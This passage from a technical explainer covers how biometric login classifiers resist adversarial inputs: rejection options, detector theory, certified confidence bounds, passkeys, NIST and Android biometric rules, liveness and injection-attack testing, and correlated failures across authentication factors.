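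Separate sensors provide stronger diversity, because changing a face image cannot raise a fingerprint score. If a fake face passes its cutoff 30 percent of the time and a fake fingerprint passes 40 percent of the time, an attacker who needs both succeeds 12 percent of the time, provided the two outcomes are independent. The fusion rule must require both samples to pass. An operator who can tolerate refusing 3 percent of genuine users could set each cutoff to refuse about 1.5 percent of them.

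With more than two samples, taking the median score also limits the influence of any single sample. Suppose an impostor's five scores are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and a fake replaces the first with 0.95. The mean rises from 0.20 to 0.37, but the median rises only from 0.20 to 0.25. Wild and colleagues compared the median with the sum rule using four fingers and a face. Without fakes, the median had a slightly higher equal error rate (EER), 0.42 percent compared with 0 for the sum rule. With one fake, the median's EER was 0.87 percent, compared with 2.32 percent for the sum rule. The median protects only while fakes are a minority, since three fakes out of five would determine the median.

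Data from separate sensors also has to stay separate all the way to the decision. If the camera and the fingerprint reader both send their data through one phone, an attacker who controls that phone may be able to replace both samples.

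## Refusing to decide: rejection options and detectors

Instead of accepting or refusing a claimant, a gate with a rejection option can decline to decide and ask for other evidence, such as a passcode. This gives a genuine user with a poor selfie another way in, but an attacker who can't supply the other evidence still stays out.

The third outcome therefore improves security only when the gate declines to decide on inputs it would otherwise have accepted. Suppose a gate accepts at 0.7 and asks for a passcode between 0.5 and 0.7. This helps a genuine user who scores 0.64, but an attacker who reaches 0.71 gets in as before. The passcode helps security indirectly by making a stricter cutoff practical, because a genuine user who misses the cutoff loses only a few seconds.

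### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who studied errors in character recognition, worked out when a classifier should decline to decide. If a wrong decision carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of d, the classifier should decline whenever its highest class probability is below 1 − d. A cutoff of 0.7 is therefore right if declining is 30 percent as bad as a mistake. The background chapter of *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes such a rule as Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other rule has a lower expected loss. Developers can apply the rule using estimated probabilities, but how well it works then depends on how accurate the estimates are.

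At a login, the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let C_D be the cost of an additional check that always gives the right answer. Comparing it with the expected costs of accepting and refusing gives

accept if p > 1 − C_D / C_FA, refuse if p < C_D / C_FR, and otherwise decline.

In the earlier bank example, a false acceptance cost $5,000 and a false refusal $5, so the best single cutoff was about 0.999. If an extra check costs $0.50, the bank should accept above 0.9999, refuse below 0.1 and run the check in between. Immediate acceptance then requires odds ten times as high.

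### Risk and coverage

A selective classifier is one that can decline to make a decision. Its coverage is the share of inputs on which it makes a decision, and its risk is the error rate among those decisions. Declining more often lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the confidence scores are informative.

The table below uses the 20 invented scores from earlier to illustrate the trade-off. The gate accepts scores above the declined range and refuses scores below it. If it never declines, it uses a cutoff of 0.5. The last two columns show the results after each impostor optimises their input as in the earlier linear example, which multiplies their odds by 7.4.

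| Scores declined | Coverage | Risk | Coverage under attack | Risk under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15% | 100% | 45% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% | 8% | 75% | 47% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 40% | 0% | 55% | 45% |

Declining the uncertain cases removes every error when there is no attack, but it removes none of the risk under attack, because the optimised impostors no longer have uncertain scores. The gate also declines fewer cases under attack than it does without one.

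Tests on real models show a similar weakness. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared six methods of adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. They attacked the models with AutoAttack, which could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 brightness levels. To keep the risk at 5 percent, three strong models could classify only 18, 23 and 26 percent of the attacked images.

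Higher accuracy under attack did not reliably come with uncertainty scores that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One method averaged 69.90 percent accuracy over clean and attacked images, compared with 68.05 percent for standard adversarial training, but its uncertainty scores were slightly worse at this separation. These results may also understate the danger, since AutoAttack is not designed to make the model confident in its errors.

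### Reject classes, detectors and upper limits

The simplest design declines to decide whenever the confidence score is low. A cutoff of 0.7 already does this if the operator sends everyone below it to another check. A developer can instead add a class for inputs the model should decline, like the "unknown" class described earlier. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) cites a version by Laidlaw and Feizi that jointly learns the classifier and the region where it should decline. A third option is a separate detector, often a statistical test on the network's internal features, that checks for signs of tampering and can overrule a high score.

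These methods all look for inputs that seem doubtful or strange. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) instead looks for inputs that match a class too well. Softmax hides this excess because its outputs can't exceed 1. In the paper's example, an image classifier recognised a photograph of an arctic fox with 99 percent confidence and a top logit of about 20. It classified three altered versions as a radio, each with a confidence of 1, but their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000.

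Their method sets an upper limit on the logit of each class:

limit = Q_3 + k × (Q_3 − Q_1).

A quarter of the genuine training images' logits fall below Q_1, and three quarters fall below Q_3. If Q_1 is 6, Q_3 is 9 and k is 3, the limit is 18. With k at 3, the method wrongly flagged at most 0.07 percent of genuine images in five combinations of model and dataset.

Ozbulak and colleagues also report that the limit detects 26 percent of potential adversarial inputs on handwritten digits and up to 89 percent on large photographs. Their formula measures how much of the range from zero to the highest logit they could reach lies above the limit, not how many attacks the limit would stop. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the limit can stay below it. In the example with a limit of 18, a two-class gate with a cutoff of 0.7 would accept every logit from 0.85 to 18.

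The limit is still a useful first check that takes little computation, and it would hinder the transfer attacks described earlier. In those attacks, the attacker overshoots a substitute model's cutoff without seeing how close the result comes to the real model's limit.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to be highly confident in the right class for every change up to some size ε. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), published in 2020, Stutz, Hein and Schiele observe that this doesn't cover larger or different changes, and that attackers often succeed just beyond ε. CCAT instead teaches the model to become uncertain as an image moves away from a genuine one. They hope the model will stay uncertain beyond ε, so that the gate can decline to decide.

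Each training step works on a batch of labelled images, half of which the developer leaves unaltered. For every image x in the other half, the developer searches for the change δ, with no pixel moving by more than ε, that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. The size of this change determines a weight:

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖_∞ / ε))^ρ,

where ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest change to any pixel value and ρ is 10. The model then learns to output

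target = λ × (all probability on the right class) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every class).

With ten classes, the targets are as follows.

| Largest change as a share of ε | λ | Target for the right class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

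Finally, the developer updates the model on both halves of the batch, using the normal labels for the unaltered images.

After training, Stutz and colleagues set the threshold on 1,000 separate images, without using the attacks, so that it keeps 99 percent of the clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. For a login system, this resembles choosing a cutoff for a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1 percent.

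They then measured the robust error after thresholding. This is the share of test images for which the attacker can find a misclassified version that passes the threshold, out of those for which the attacker can find any version that passes. They used seven kinds of attack with many restarts and kept the most successful result for each image. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 in percent. The last column instead gives the share of optimised noise images that passed the threshold.

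| Model | Clean images | Trained attack type | Twice the size | L2 attack | Few pixels changed | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 83.3 |
| Adversarial training | 15.5 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| CCAT | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| Detector using local dimension | 4.9 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 70.6 | 47.0 | 0.1 |
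| Detector using distance between features | 4.9 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 49.8 | 2.4 |

Even with the threshold, the ordinary network had an error of 100 percent on the attack type used in training, compared with 62.7 percent for adversarial training and 68.4 percent for CCAT. CCAT had the advantage on attacks it had not seen in training. On an L2 attack, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes (here to 2) instead of the largest single change, CCAT had an error of 52.2 percent, compared with 98.4 percent for adversarial training. The two detectors caught nearly all the optimised noise but failed against small changes to real photographs, even though the attacks did not specifically target the detectors.

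The 52.2 percent for CCAT must be too low, however. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.03, the limit for the trained attack type, gives an L2 size of 0.03 × √3072 ≈ 1.66. Every change the trained type allows is therefore also a valid L2 attack of size 2. Since the trained type caused an error of 68.4 percent, the true L2 error must be at least about 60 percent, even allowing for differences in how many images pass the threshold. The L2 attacks evidently missed many inputs that would have worked.

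Later tests confirmed that CCAT was weaker than it had appeared. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues attacked it with stronger methods and measured an error of 72.3 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.0 percent for adversarial training with a confidence threshold and about 43 percent for their own method. In all three cases, the model could decline any altered image without penalty, and the thresholds were set so that it declined about 5 percent of correctly classified clean images instead of 1 percent.

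Sournac and colleagues introduced another successor in July 2026. Their network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and training penalises changes in that evidence under attack. The method achieved the best balance of accuracy and uncertainty in their benchmark, with an average accuracy of 71.84 percent over clean and attacked images. But it misclassified about 44 percent of attacked images before declining any. They did not compare it with CCAT or the method by Chen and colleagues.

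### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered image and classifying it correctly are equivalent tasks, if computing time doesn't matter. The equivalence holds up to a factor of 2 in the size of the change.

A detector here is a classifier that can also decline to answer. It is robust at distance ε on a sample x with true class y if it classifies x as y and, for every other input within ε of x, either answers y or declines. By the theorem, anyone with such a detector can construct a classifier that never declines and whose robust error at distance ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε.

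The new classifier first runs the detector on the input x̂ and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does label, and returns that label. If it finds none, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust for x at distance ε and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂.

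- If the detector answers on x̂, the answer must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- If the detector declines and the search finds x′, then x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x, so the detector's answer on x′ must also be y.
- The search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector classifies x as y.

The classifier is therefore right in every case. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

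Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector declines an input whenever it finds another input within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. It may decline more clean images, because it declines any that lie within ε/2 of a decision boundary.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims of 14 published detectors. One paper reported 75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9, counting a refusal to classify an altered image as a success. This implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached only 30 percent. Twelve of the 14 claims implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Another paper reported that its detector for handwritten digits was robust at a distance greater than the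 average gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker turn one digit into another.

The most likely explanation is poor testing. Most of the papers showed that their detector caught some fixed attacks but did not try attacks designed to evade it. Results for detectors with proven guarantees fit the theorem much better. One such detector achieved 37 percent accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8 brightness levels, while the best certified classifier achieved 39 percent against changes of up to 4.

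The theorem does not prove that robust detectors are impossible or that the 12 claims are false. Nor does it show that detection is as hard as robust classification in practice, because searching through all nearby inputs would take far too long with a neural network. An efficient detector could therefore exist even if no equally robust classifier were fast enough to use. Tramèr's scepticism also depends on his judgement that unlimited computing time at the moment of classification would probably not make today's classifiers much more robust.

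The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The number of neighbouring pixels a patch covers doesn't satisfy it, so the proof doesn't cover patches such as printed eyeglass frames when their size is measured that way. It also doesn't cover an attacker who submits an input that isn't close to any genuine sample. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved a different equivalence for classification, between detecting adversarial inputs and handling them correctly, when both attacker and defender have limited resources.

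### Charging for needless refusals

Tramèr's definition lets a detector decline any altered image without penalty, even if the change is tiny, so a high score can hide many such refusals. Chen and colleagues show this with CCAT on handwritten digits. It declined only 1.82 percent of clean images and reached 75.5 percent accuracy under attack under this definition. But for 99.3 percent of the test images, it declined some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

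They therefore charge for declining according to the size r of the change. One of their cost functions is

cost of declining = (1 − r/ε)^t.

If ε is 8 brightness levels and t is 2, rejecting an image that differs by 2 levels gives a loss of 0.56, while rejecting one that differs by 6 levels gives a loss of 0.06. A misclassification always gives a loss of 1. The attacker picks whichever change causes the greater loss, and the total robust loss is the average over all test images.

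Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR) uses an adversarially trained classifier and searches near each input for another that the classifier would label differently. If it finds one, it rejects the original input. On CIFAR-10, the search takes ten gradient steps and changes each pixel by at most 0.0055, or about 1.4 brightness levels. The table shows the total robust loss for attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

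| Method | Declining altered images is free | Declining costs 1 for changes up to 5% of ε | Gradual cost with t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

CCAT's loss rises to the maximum as soon as it is penalized for declining images with very small changes. CPR's loss hardly changes under that penalty, so CPR rarely lowers its loss by declining images it could have classified. For changes of 16 brightness levels, however, CPR's loss was 0.829 even without a penalty for declining, so most attacks still succeeded.

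Deliberate changes to a genuine user's sample matter less at a login, where an impostor normally can't make them. Ordinary camera noise more often causes needless refusals, and an operator can measure its effect directly. But CCAT's sensitivity to tiny changes suggests that a model trained to reject suspicious inputs may also reject genuine users when conditions change slightly.

For a linear gate, CPR amounts to a stricter cutoff. In the earlier example, a change of 0.0055 per feature can move the logit by 0.55. If the gate accepts an input only when every point within that distance also scores at least 0.7, the input must have a logit of at least 0.85 + 0.55 = 1.40, which is a score of 0.80. In a neural network, the search can impose a larger margin where the score changes quickly and a smaller one where it changes slowly, which no fixed cutoff can do.

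### Certified low confidence

Training a model to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee that it will. A certificate provides that guarantee within a given distance of an input by proving an upper bound on the confidence score, similar to the bounds used in certified calibration.

In the linear example, changing every feature by up to ε raises the logit by at most 100ε. An unfamiliar image with an initial score of 0.01 therefore can't score above 0.027 when ε is 0.01, or above 0.17 when ε is 0.03. Its score stays below a cutoff of 0.7 until ε reaches 14 brightness levels, the same change that the earlier attack needed.

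For neural networks, *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) uses interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could take for any input within ε. This gives an upper bound on the final confidence. The bound is often higher than the true maximum because different units may not be able to reach their extremes together, and this shortens the distance that can be certified. Training to lower the bound on unfamiliar images produced a digit classifier with guaranteed low confidence on letters, even though its training included no letters.

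Another approach is to estimate the probability g that an input is familiar and mix it into the score:

score = g × s + (1 − g) / K,

where s is the ordinary classifier's confidence and K is the number of classes. With ten classes, a proof that g stays below 0.2 near some image keeps the score below 0.28, whatever s is. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) obtains g from simple models of how familiar and unfamiliar data spread out. It proves low confidence within a ball around a given input and also everywhere beyond an explicit minimum distance from the training data, which prevents the runaway confidence of ordinary ReLU networks. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) trains a separate network to supply g, so the original classifier keeps its accuracy.

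Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs remains a problem despite these proofs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) treats it as a threat to deployed classifiers. The paper describes the widely adopted remedy as training classifiers to give low confidence on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs, such as noise, corrupted images, mixtures of classes or unrelated datasets. This training doesn't certify low confidence on inputs that don't resemble the stand-ins.

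### When the attacker may submit any input

A certificate for a ball around one image offers little protection against an attacker who can submit any file. If a face image has 37,632 values between 0 and 1 and the certificate allows each to change by 0.05, the ball fills at most a fraction 10^(−37,632) of the possible inputs. No collection of certified test images could cover a meaningful share of the rest. Calculating the bound for each login does not help, because the upper bound on scores around an input that scores 0.9 can't be lower than 0.9.

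A guarantee of low confidence on every input beyond some distance from the training data is more useful, because it would stop all noise images far enough from real faces. But it doesn't stop an attacker who stays within that distance, for example with an ordinary-looking face that happens to match the wrong template. The 100-query attack on Rekognition used generated faces that passed the service's face detector, and a model of familiar data would probably classify them as familiar too.

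*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first nontrivial guarantees for completely arbitrary inputs. Its algorithm rarely misclassifies test inputs or declines genuine ones, even against an attacker with full access and unlimited computing power. It works for any family of classifiers with limited VC dimension, a measure of complexity.

To achieve this, the algorithm has to see all the unlabelled test inputs before it classifies any of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires both this early access and the option to decline, and *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) reports a proof that the unlabelled inputs are necessary. A login gate has to answer each person within seconds, so an operator could use the method only to review the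 day's logins.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, consider a defender who must publish a model and a rule for flagging inputs before the attacker chooses any inputs. They prove that every learnable classification task has a single attack that fools every weaker defender, a single defence that withstands every weaker attacker, or both. "Weaker" here means having roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources.

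The theorem does not identify which case applies to face recognition, and its definition of a successful defence is too weak for a login. The defence only has to answer enough of the attacker's inputs correctly or flag them at a different rate from natural inputs. For one choice of parameters, the guarantee allows errors on 54 percent of the attacker's inputs, or a difference of only 0.001 between the flagging rates.

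The guarantee by Goldwasser and colleagues also limits an average error rate. In a batch of 10,000 logins, an error rate of 0.1 percent still allows ten wrong decisions, and all ten could be false acceptances of the same attacker.

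## Adding factors, liveness checks and retry limits

A login can stay secure even after an attacker fools its classifier, if it requires more than a high score. Multi-factor authentication is the usual way to do this. It requires different kinds of evidence, such as a face and a particular phone, so an attacker with an image that scores 0.99 still needs the phone.

### A passkey login

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. When a customer registers with a bank, their phone creates both keys, keeps the private one and sends the bank the public one. Every later login follows the same steps:

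1. The bank sends a challenge c, a fresh random number. NIST requires at least 64 bits.
2. The phone finds the private key that belongs to the bank's web address and asks the customer for a face, a fingerprint or a PIN.
3. The phone compares the face with its stored template. If the score reaches the cutoff, the phone unlocks the private key.
4. The phone computes a signature s = Sign(private key, c) and sends it to the bank.
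5. The bank uses the public key to check that s is a valid signature of c, and admits the customer if it is.

The bank never receives a face or a score, so sending a forged face to its server achieves nothing, and the 100-query face attack has no scores to work with. A recording of an earlier login is useless because the challenge has changed. A fake website can't relay the login because the signature is valid only for the web address that requested it. One-time codes don't prevent relaying, because a customer can type one into a fake site and the attacker can immediately enter it at the real one.

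The cutoff still matters if a thief has the phone, because fooling its camera would unlock the key. But the thief can attack only that one phone, and the owner can ask the bank to cancel its key.

The bank has to trust the phone to check the user's face. Some devices report whether the user passed, and NIST requires the bank to treat the login as single-factor if the report shows they didn't. Somebody who extracts the private key can sign any challenge and fake the report, so good phones keep the key in protected hardware that other software can't read. A device can also send a signed statement about its manufacturer and security features, which helps the bank decide whether to trust the device.

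### Comparing faces on a server

With central matching, the phone sends a face image to a server, which holds the templates and applies the cutoff. If the face is the only evidence, anyone who can send the server a suitable file can try to enter any account from anywhere. NIST recommends comparing on the user's device because attacks on a central system can reach many more people.

As calculated earlier, an attacker who tried 30 ordinary faces on each of 10,000 accounts would open about 30 of them at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000. To make the same attempts against accounts protected by passkeys, the attacker would need the phones of all 10,000 account holders.

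Central matching is hard to avoid when someone opens an account remotely, because the bank has no registered device yet and needs to compare a selfie with an identity document. The bank can still require a registered device at later logins.

### What NIST requires

Volume SP 800-63B-4 of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) applies to US federal agencies. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table gives its main rules for biometrics.

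| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Use biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, and always offer a non-biometric alternative | – |
| False matches | FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, for zero-effort impostors | – |
| False non-matches | – | FNMR below 5% |
| Threshold | Keep it fixed | – |
| Liveness checks | Use them for faces | Use them for fingerprints and irises, and show in tests that the system accepts less than 7% of fakes |
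| Voice | Do not use voice comparison | – |
| Place of comparison | If central, authenticate the sensor or device first and protect the connection | Compare on the user's device |
| Sensor | – | Check its performance and integrity |
| Failed attempts in a row | Stop at 50, or at 100 with a liveness check | – |

A physical authenticator is something the user has, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. Under the first rule, a face match is never enough on its own, however high its score.

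NIST gives several reasons for this caution. The false match rate doesn't account for people who try to impersonate the user. Faces and fingerprints aren't secret, since anyone can photograph a face or lift a print from a glass. A user also can't easily replace a stolen biometric, because methods for cancelling and reissuing templates aren't widely available.

### The arithmetic of retries

The full rule limits failed attempts in two stages. After five failures in a row, or ten if the system has a qualifying liveness check, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with a liveness check, the system must disable biometric login and offer another method if one is available. An attacker can use all 50 attempts in about 23 minutes, or all 100 in 45 minutes.

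The table applies the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − f)^n, to three kinds of impostor. It assumes that each of the n attempts succeeds independently with probability f. For the first impostor, f is the maximum FMR that NIST allows. The second resembles the user in traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. In a US government test, the median system's FMR was about 11 times as high for demographically similar pairs as for random ones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The third uses a fake that the system accepts 7 percent of the time.

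| Attempts | Ordinary impostor | Similar impostor | Impostor with a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 1.1% | 52% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 5.4% | 97% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 10.4% | 99.9% |

Retry limits work well against ordinary impostors. Ten attempts at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 are about as risky as ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN. The limits are weak against fakes if each attempt has an independent chance of success, but that assumption is too pessimistic when the outcome depends mainly on the fake itself. If 7 percent of masks always work and the rest never do, a thief with one mask has a 7 percent chance however often they try.

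The same caveat applies to the other columns. The 0.5 percent figure applies to 50 different people each trying the phone once, because 50 attempts by one stranger are not independent.

NIST's higher retry limit for systems with liveness checks doubles the risk from ordinary impostors, from 0.5 to 1 percent. That increase is reasonable if the check stops most fakes. However, the 7 percent figure is only a recommendation, so it is somewhat unclear how good a check has to be to justify the extra attempts.

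The limits also count only consecutive failures. Someone in the same household could make four attempts a day indefinitely, because each successful login by the owner resets the count.

### Android's spoof acceptance rate

Google reached a similar view of false match rates some years before these rules. Mohan (2018) explained in *Better Biometrics in Android P* that phone makers had measured biometric unlocking with two rates from machine learning, the false accept rate and the false reject rate. Both describe accuracy on random samples and don't account for an active attacker. Google therefore added the spoof acceptance rate (SAR), which measures how often a phone accepts a copy of the user's trait, such as a photograph or voice recording. It also added a rate for people who imitate the user, for example by copying their accent.

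Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* now uses the SAR to sort biometrics into three classes.

| Class | SAR | False acceptance rate | Longest time before the phone asks for a PIN or password | Use by apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 7% | 1 in 50,000 | 72 hours | Yes |
| 2 | 7–20% | 1 in 50,000 | 24 hours | Yes, but cannot unlock an app's stored keys |
| 1 | 20–30% | 1 in 50,000 | 24 hours | No |

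All three classes have the same limit on false acceptances, so a test with ordinary impostors couldn't distinguish a phone that accepts 5 percent of fakes from one that accepts 30 percent. Phones in the two weaker classes also require the PIN or password after four hours idle or three failed attempts.

To measure the SAR, testers enrol at least ten people. For each kind of fake, they first look for the position and angle at which it works best, then make at least ten attempts per person from there. If S_i of the U attempts on person i succeed and there are E people,

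SAR = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_E) / (U × E).

Seven successes in 100 attempts give a SAR of 7 percent. Android recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which takes 385 attempts per person and about 32 hours, according to its table. With that margin, a phone that scores 7 percent could have a true rate from 2 to 12 percent.

An average over many kinds of fake can hide a serious weakness to one of them. Even in Class 3, the phone may accept up to 40 percent of one kind, although Android strongly recommends no more than 7 percent. A thief would choose that kind. At 40 percent, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 92 percent.

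Mohan explains that Google chose 7 percent because most fingerprint readers at the time scored about that. Google used it as a starting point for other traits and noted that it might lower the limit as sensors improved. The limit for the strongest class is still 7 percent.

Android's face tests mainly use copies of the user's face, such as photographs, videos and masks. Android acknowledges that the tests do not cover light patterns or crafted images that match many people. It says nobody has yet shown that such attacks work against depth-sensing face systems, but sees no reason in principle why they couldn't. A low SAR is therefore weak evidence that a system resists optimised patterns like the printed eyeglass frames.

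### Fakes at the camera and files behind it

Liveness checks try to confirm that a real person is in front of the sensor. Active checks ask the person to do something, such as turn their head, while passive checks only analyse the image. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes a 2026 report on US Department of Homeland Security tests of 18 such systems. Three of the six active systems kept the share of fakes they accepted within the test's limit, but only one of the 12 passive systems did.

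| System | Fakes accepted as live | Genuine people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Anonymous active system | 0% | about 6% |

In its announcement, Paravision (2026) describes its system as more secure than the best active one. The claim holds against the Idemia system, which met all the test's thresholds, but not against the anonymous system, which stopped every fake but narrowly missed the limit on refusals. The Idemia check took 23 seconds on average, a long time for a daily login.

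An injection attack bypasses the camera by replacing the data between the sensor and the processing software, as Carta shows in *Injection attack* (2025). Even a perfect liveness check on a phone's camera doesn't help if the server accepts a file from another source, although the processing software may detect signs of manipulation in an injected video.

In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, Chris Allgrove of the biometric testing laboratory Ingenium describes presentation attack detection as fairly mature and injection as the industry's main fear in 2026. The first injection may take more skill than holding up a photograph, but an attacker can then repeat it many times. He also mentions an online community of 45,000 users that shares information about such attacks. Ingenium sells tests for this problem, so Allgrove has an interest in emphasising it, but the point about scale follows directly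 from how central matching works.

An operator can defend against injection by checking where the data came from, for example by requiring the sensor to sign it, or by inspecting the data for signs that it is fake. Signing should be more reliable because it does not depend on how realistic the fake looks. But many ordinary webcams and phone cameras have no such protection, and experts at the European Association for Biometrics do not expect it to become mandatory soon, as Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports.

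The European specification CEN/TS 18099 is the only standard in operation for testing resistance to injection attacks. An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is still a working draft, according to ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, also certifies biometric products. The contents of its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) list injection attacks only for remote identity checks by face, but according to Allgrove, the group has since added them to its certification of biometric components.

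Some European rules already require these tests. Companies that issue credentials for the EU's digital identity wallets need a high-level certificate for injection detection and an equivalent one for presentation attack detection, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*.

A certificate covers less than its name might imply. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish standards institute's page for the current European edition, lists presentation attacks and attacks at any other point in the system as out of scope. The test would not cover an attacker who replaces the feature vector, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, or changes the score.

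Public test results are scarce and come mostly from vendors. iProov, which sells face verification, reported that Ingenium tested its system for 40 days without finding an injection method that worked, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *CEN/TS 18099 exposes the biometric injection validation gap*. That is a serious effort compared with running a fixed list of known attacks, but it shows only what one team could do in that time. Allgrove warns that such results lose value as attacks improve, so laboratories need to repeat the tests.

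### When factors fail together

People often argue for multi-factor authentication by multiplying probabilities. If an attacker can defeat the face check 1 percent of the time and the device check 1 percent of the time, both should fail only once in 10,000 attacks. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(device fails) × P(face fails, given that the device fails).

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the second is the same whether or not the device check has failed. If the two checks always fail together, the combined failure probability is 1 percent, and the second factor adds no protection.

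Even rare shared failures can dominate the total. Suppose one attack in 1,000 involves malware that defeats both checks at once, and in all the others the checks fail independently 1 percent of the time each. The probability that both fail is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011,

which is 11 times the simple product. Making the face check ten times better would lower it only to about 0.0010.

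American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes* reports that thieves in New York took phones from incapacitated people in bars, held them up to the owners' faces, opened the banking apps and sent themselves money. The thieves needed no technical skill, and the classifier made no mistake, because the face was genuine. Whoever took the phone also had access to the owner's face, so the two factors failed together. In these thefts, the probability of passing the face check given a stolen phone was close to 1.

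JPMorganChase responded in September 2025 with an option to require the phone's PIN when opening its app. Getting past the face check doesn't give a thief the PIN, but the thief may have learned it by watching the owner type it. Three quarters of new biometric users and more than half of existing ones turned the option on. The bank also reports that customers who use a similar feature on its website are three times less likely to lose their accounts to fraudsters. But those customers chose the feature, so they may be more careful in other ways.

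Malware on the phone is a more general cause of shared failure. An attacker who controls the operating system might feed a false image to the face check or read a one-time code sent by text message. NIST accepts two separate channels on one phone as long as the phone doesn't leak information from one to the other, but a compromised phone may leak it.

Protected hardware limits what an attacker who controls the operating system can do. Android's two stronger biometric classes require it to stop such an attacker from reading raw biometric data or injecting false data into the face or fingerprint check. Malware might still wait for the owner to log in and then send a payment from the open session. A separate device that displays each payment for the customer to approve would protect against this, but customers would have to carry it.

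### Recovery and other ways in

People lose phones, so every passkey system needs a way to restore access, and an attacker can use it too. Suppose that each year the passkey fails for one account in a million, while attackers take over one in 1,000 through a recovery code sent by email. The combined risk is about one in 1,000, so improving the face classifier would not noticeably reduce it.

NIST bars agencies from using email to authenticate someone through a second channel, because email accounts are too vulnerable, but the ban does not cover emailed recovery codes. Synchronised passkeys make recovery easier by copying the private key to the user's other devices, usually through a cloud service, but an attacker who gets into that service may be able to obtain the key. For its highest level of assurance, NIST therefore requires keys that can't leave their hardware.

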